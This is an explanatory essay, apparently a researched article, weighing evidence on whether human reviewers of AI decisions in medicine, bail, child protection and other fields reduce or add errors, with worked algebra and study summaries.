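If reviewers change more right decisions than wrong ones, an organisation would make fewer mistakes without them. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that this may soon be true of doctors who supervise AI. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect AI to be ready to act alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and think keeping a doctor to correct its errors is likely to make care worse.

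### The case for the machine alone

If a hospital tests a model and its doctors on the same cases and the model is right more often, then the model is also right more often when the two disagree. A doctor who overruled the model at every disagreement would therefore add errors, and one who can't tell which disagreements to pursue would do better to accept the model's answers. People also tend to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, which is called *algorithm aversion*. Emanuel and his co-authors say that about 75% of studies on the subject find this tendency, and that it is strongest among experts. They add that doctors may lose skill as they rely on AI, and that by 2017 chess programs playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and programs.

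epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports a trial in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians using it had 76%. But nearly all the medical evidence comes from written or simulated cases, and in one comparison the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Consulting a model while working on a case is also different from accepting or changing its finished answer, as a reviewer does. Two of the article's four authors have a commercial interest in AI that treats patients by itself. The article makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

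### When review adds errors

Review lowers the error rate only if the ratio of the catch rate *c* to the false override rate *f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the machine's error rate. This threshold is the number of right outputs the machine produces for every wrong one.

If a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs, whether review lowers the error rate depends on how often the machine errs. If the machine errs in 10% of cases, the reviewer misses errors in 4% of all cases and introduces them in 4.5%, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, the reviewer misses errors in 0.4% and introduces them in 4.95%, so the error rate rises from 1% to 5.35%. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when the machine errs in *f*/(*c* + *f*) of cases, where *c* is the share of errors caught and *f* is the share of correct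 outputs wrongly changed. For this reviewer, that is about 7.7%. To lower a 1% error rate without catching a larger share of errors, the reviewer would have to wrongly change fewer than about 0.6% of correct outputs.

The condition also means that reviewers must correct more mistakes than they introduce. In 1,000 cases, a reviewer makes 60 corrections and 45 mistakes when the machine has a 10% error rate, but 6 corrections and about 50 mistakes when it has a 1% error rate. An organisation can test this with fairly little work by investigating a random sample of the decisions its reviewers changed, without having to find the errors they missed. Reviewers who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones change both at the same rate, so they help only if the machine is wrong more than half the time.

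The same condition applies to AI reviewers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a language model that reviewed its own answers caught a larger share of errors than any other reviewer tested, but it also rejected 35% of the right answers, so accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain, so catch rate alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a reviewer.

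### Weighing errors by their harm

A count of errors treats them all alike. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that software which misreads a letter in a paragraph does far less damage than software which reads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. Let *H* be the average harm from a machine error that stands, *W* the average harm from a wrong change, and *K* the cost of reviewing one case, all in the same units. Review is worthwhile if

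*ecH* > (1 − *e*)*fW* + *K*.

If the machine has a 1% error rate and the reviewer is the same, review is worthwhile, leaving aside its cost, only if a machine error does more than 8.25 times as much harm as a wrong change.

Rare, severe errors can easily raise the average that far. Suppose the 1% machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. Ninety-eight are minor, with a harm of 1 each, and two are severe, with a harm of 1,000 each, for a total of 2,098. The reviewer removes 60% of this harm but makes 495 wrong changes, with a harm of 1 each. Errors rise from 100 to 535, but total harm falls from 2,098 to about 1,334.

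This result depends on the reviewer catching severe errors as well as minor ones. If the reviewer caught fewer than about 22% of the severe errors, review would do more harm than good. The result also depends on the reviewer's wrong changes being mild. If more than about one in 650 of them were severe, the benefit would disappear. A bank employee who wrongly holds a payment usually causes only a delay, but a doctor who wrongly cancels a treatment may cause as much harm as the machine's worst error.

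### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the main evidence that people worsen the results of machines that outperform them. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to human review. Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

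The average combines opposite results. Where the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI. Where the person was better alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. In one of the studies, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People were right about 55% of the hotel reviews alone and 69% with AI, so involving them raised the error rate from the AI's 27% to 31%. With the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with AI, so involving them cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, which required correcting at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

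Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and the results from 420 papers were similar. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also gave results for AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

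"Performance" in these studies can include speed or creative quality, so *g* does not measure error rates alone. The baseline also assumes that an employer knows in advance whether the person or the AI is better, and it is slightly too demanding because it takes the higher of two noisy scores. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. Even so, two almost entirely separate sets of studies found the same pattern, which is good evidence that people often fail to improve on a machine that is better than they are. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), for example, a lie-detection model was right about 90% of the time, and people who saw its judgements were right 76% of the time.

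Alternatively, the person and the machine can judge separately, and a fixed rule can combine their answers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes gains from statistical combination as well documented. But Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found almost none on a mixture of questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of online participants was correct on 49.9%. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised the score to only 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of questions, so even choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have reached only about 78%. The participants were not specialists, and experts would presumably have been right on more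 of the questions the AI got wrong.

### Judges who override risk scores

Professionals with real cases might do better than volunteers. In a large city in the eastern United States, an algorithm predicts whether a defendant released before trial will miss court or commit a new offence, and a judge can override its recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied whether these overrides improved decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges released some defendants whom strict judges would have detained. The researchers used the behaviour of these released defendants to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient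 judge would not look inaccurate simply for being lenient.

Overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, puts the number of judges at 62, so only about six did better.

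The court could not easily have identified these six in advance. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but their politics and years of experience resembled those of the other judges. They differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race, than the less accurate judges did. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Giving every judge the same freedom to override the algorithm therefore adds both useful knowledge and noise to the decisions.

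Judges may also override a score for reasons other than accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that these judges were nevertheless lenient to young defendants with high scores, and used the scores less over time. The public safety gains the designers expected did not appear. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may accept that the risk is high and still think a long sentence unjust. This explanation fits the bail study less well, because judges there are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct.

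Overrides can also treat people unequally, which an average false override rate would not show. In a study of bail in Kentucky, Albright found that recommendations of leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations.

### Child-protection workers who resisted wrong scores

The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection hotline workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate a family. For a time the system miscalculated some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated those scores and checked whether the workers had followed the incorrect ones.

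Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose scores should have been higher, but only around 30% of the others. Among the families they investigated, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers were evidently responding to a real difference between the two groups, but they may not have noticed that the scores were wrong, since they could have reached the right decision from the call and the family's records. They did take some account of the tool, because their decisions had moved closer to its scores after the county introduced it.

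The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The system marked the highest-risk families for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Workers investigated 66% of all the families it marked and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. If the recalculated score were always right, overruling the system would have reduced errors only if about 40% or more of the marks were mistaken. That standard is too harsh, because workers are supposed to consider more than the score. The study shows that experienced staff can resist a faulty score, but it does not show that they made fewer errors than a working algorithm would have made alone.

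De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that these workers may have done better than many people in laboratory studies of automation bias because they could still hear the allegation and see the correct records, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. Workers who learn the job while using the score might not do as well.

### Information the machine did not have

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial involving 4,681 children in a similar child-protection system. Teams of social workers saw a risk score for some families but not for others. Access to the score cut children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. The algorithm used only past welfare records, while the teams also knew about the current allegation. The teams' notes suggest that the score let them concentrate on what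 had changed in the family.

Grimon and Mills conclude that the teams and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the score helped the teams, because the algorithm did not decide any family's case in the trial. Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if it had, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. They estimated that children fared slightly better under the teams, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence was clearer that the algorithm alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children.

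Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, also found that giving supervisors a score reduced later reports of maltreatment, in a trial with 4,752 referrals. This is further evidence that a machine can help people, but it doesn't show that people improve on the machine. An experiment in Peru by Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), reported in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, comes closer to testing the machine alone, though on a different kind of decision. When an algorithm replaced managers in assigning environmental cases to analysts, the share completed on time fell by 5 percentage points.

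A reviewer's extra information helps only if they combine it sensibly with the machine's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat a machine's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. For example, suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a positive test raises the probability to 33%. If a doctor has already accounted for the test, and an AI system then gives a warning based on the same test, the doctor's estimate should stay at 33%. A doctor who treats the warning as new evidence of equal strength would raise the estimate to 69%.

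In this model, if the person and the machine have mostly different information, the two together outperform either alone at some stage of the machine's improvement. If they have mostly the same information, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the machine alone as the machine improves. In both cases, the machine alone eventually performs best if people never get better at using its advice. A reviewer's advantage can also disappear when someone gives the machine the missing information. The agency in Grimon and Mills's trial chose to keep the current allegation out of the algorithm, and the teams might have added less to a system that could read it.

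### What the comparison leaves out

An error rate measured in ordinary conditions may not last. Suppose a machine errs in 1% of cases for eleven months and then, after a faulty update, in 40% for one month. With the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of right outputs, the error rate in the bad month would be 19%. But if that reviewer checked every case all year, the yearly rate would be about 6.5%, compared with 4.3% without review, because of the wrong changes in the good months. Using the reviewer only in the bad month would bring the yearly rate down to 2.5%. However, someone would have to notice the change quickly, and most of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment did not.

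Attackers look for cases that an automated system gets wrong, so its performance on ordinary cases is a poor guide to its performance under attack. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a shopping platform and sellers that learn to exploit AI shopping agents. When customers ignored the agent and chose the best product themselves in 10% to 20% of purchases, the harm fell by only 9% to 20%. When they did so in half of purchases, it fell by 59%. The simulation favors review because it assumes that customers who override the agent always choose the best product.

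A single error rate also does not distinguish a thousand unrelated errors from one error repeated a thousand times. A machine may make the same mistake in every similar case. Reviewers who disagree with one another would probably stop some of these mistakes, and their complaints might expose the pattern. They offer less protection if they share the machine's blind spots. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that the judgements of people and machines may agree because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions.

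Ordinary review can help with kinds of error that the AI never detects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checking American food benefits for payment errors. Even if the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, 21 jurisdictions would meet their target for payment errors if reviewers checked only the flagged cases. Adding ordinary review would raise this to 27, because ordinary reviewers also look at cases the AI has not flagged. That reason is sound, though the numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions.

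For some decisions, people disagree about what counts as an error. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing which outcome to predict, and how to measure accuracy, is a value judgement. The algorithm in Grimon and Mills's trial predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care, which depends partly on social workers' decisions. A worker who departs from the algorithm's ranking might be misjudging the risk, or might think that another investigation would not help that child. If the agency let the algorithm decide alone, people would still make a value judgement, but they would make it once, for all families, when they chose what the algorithm should predict.
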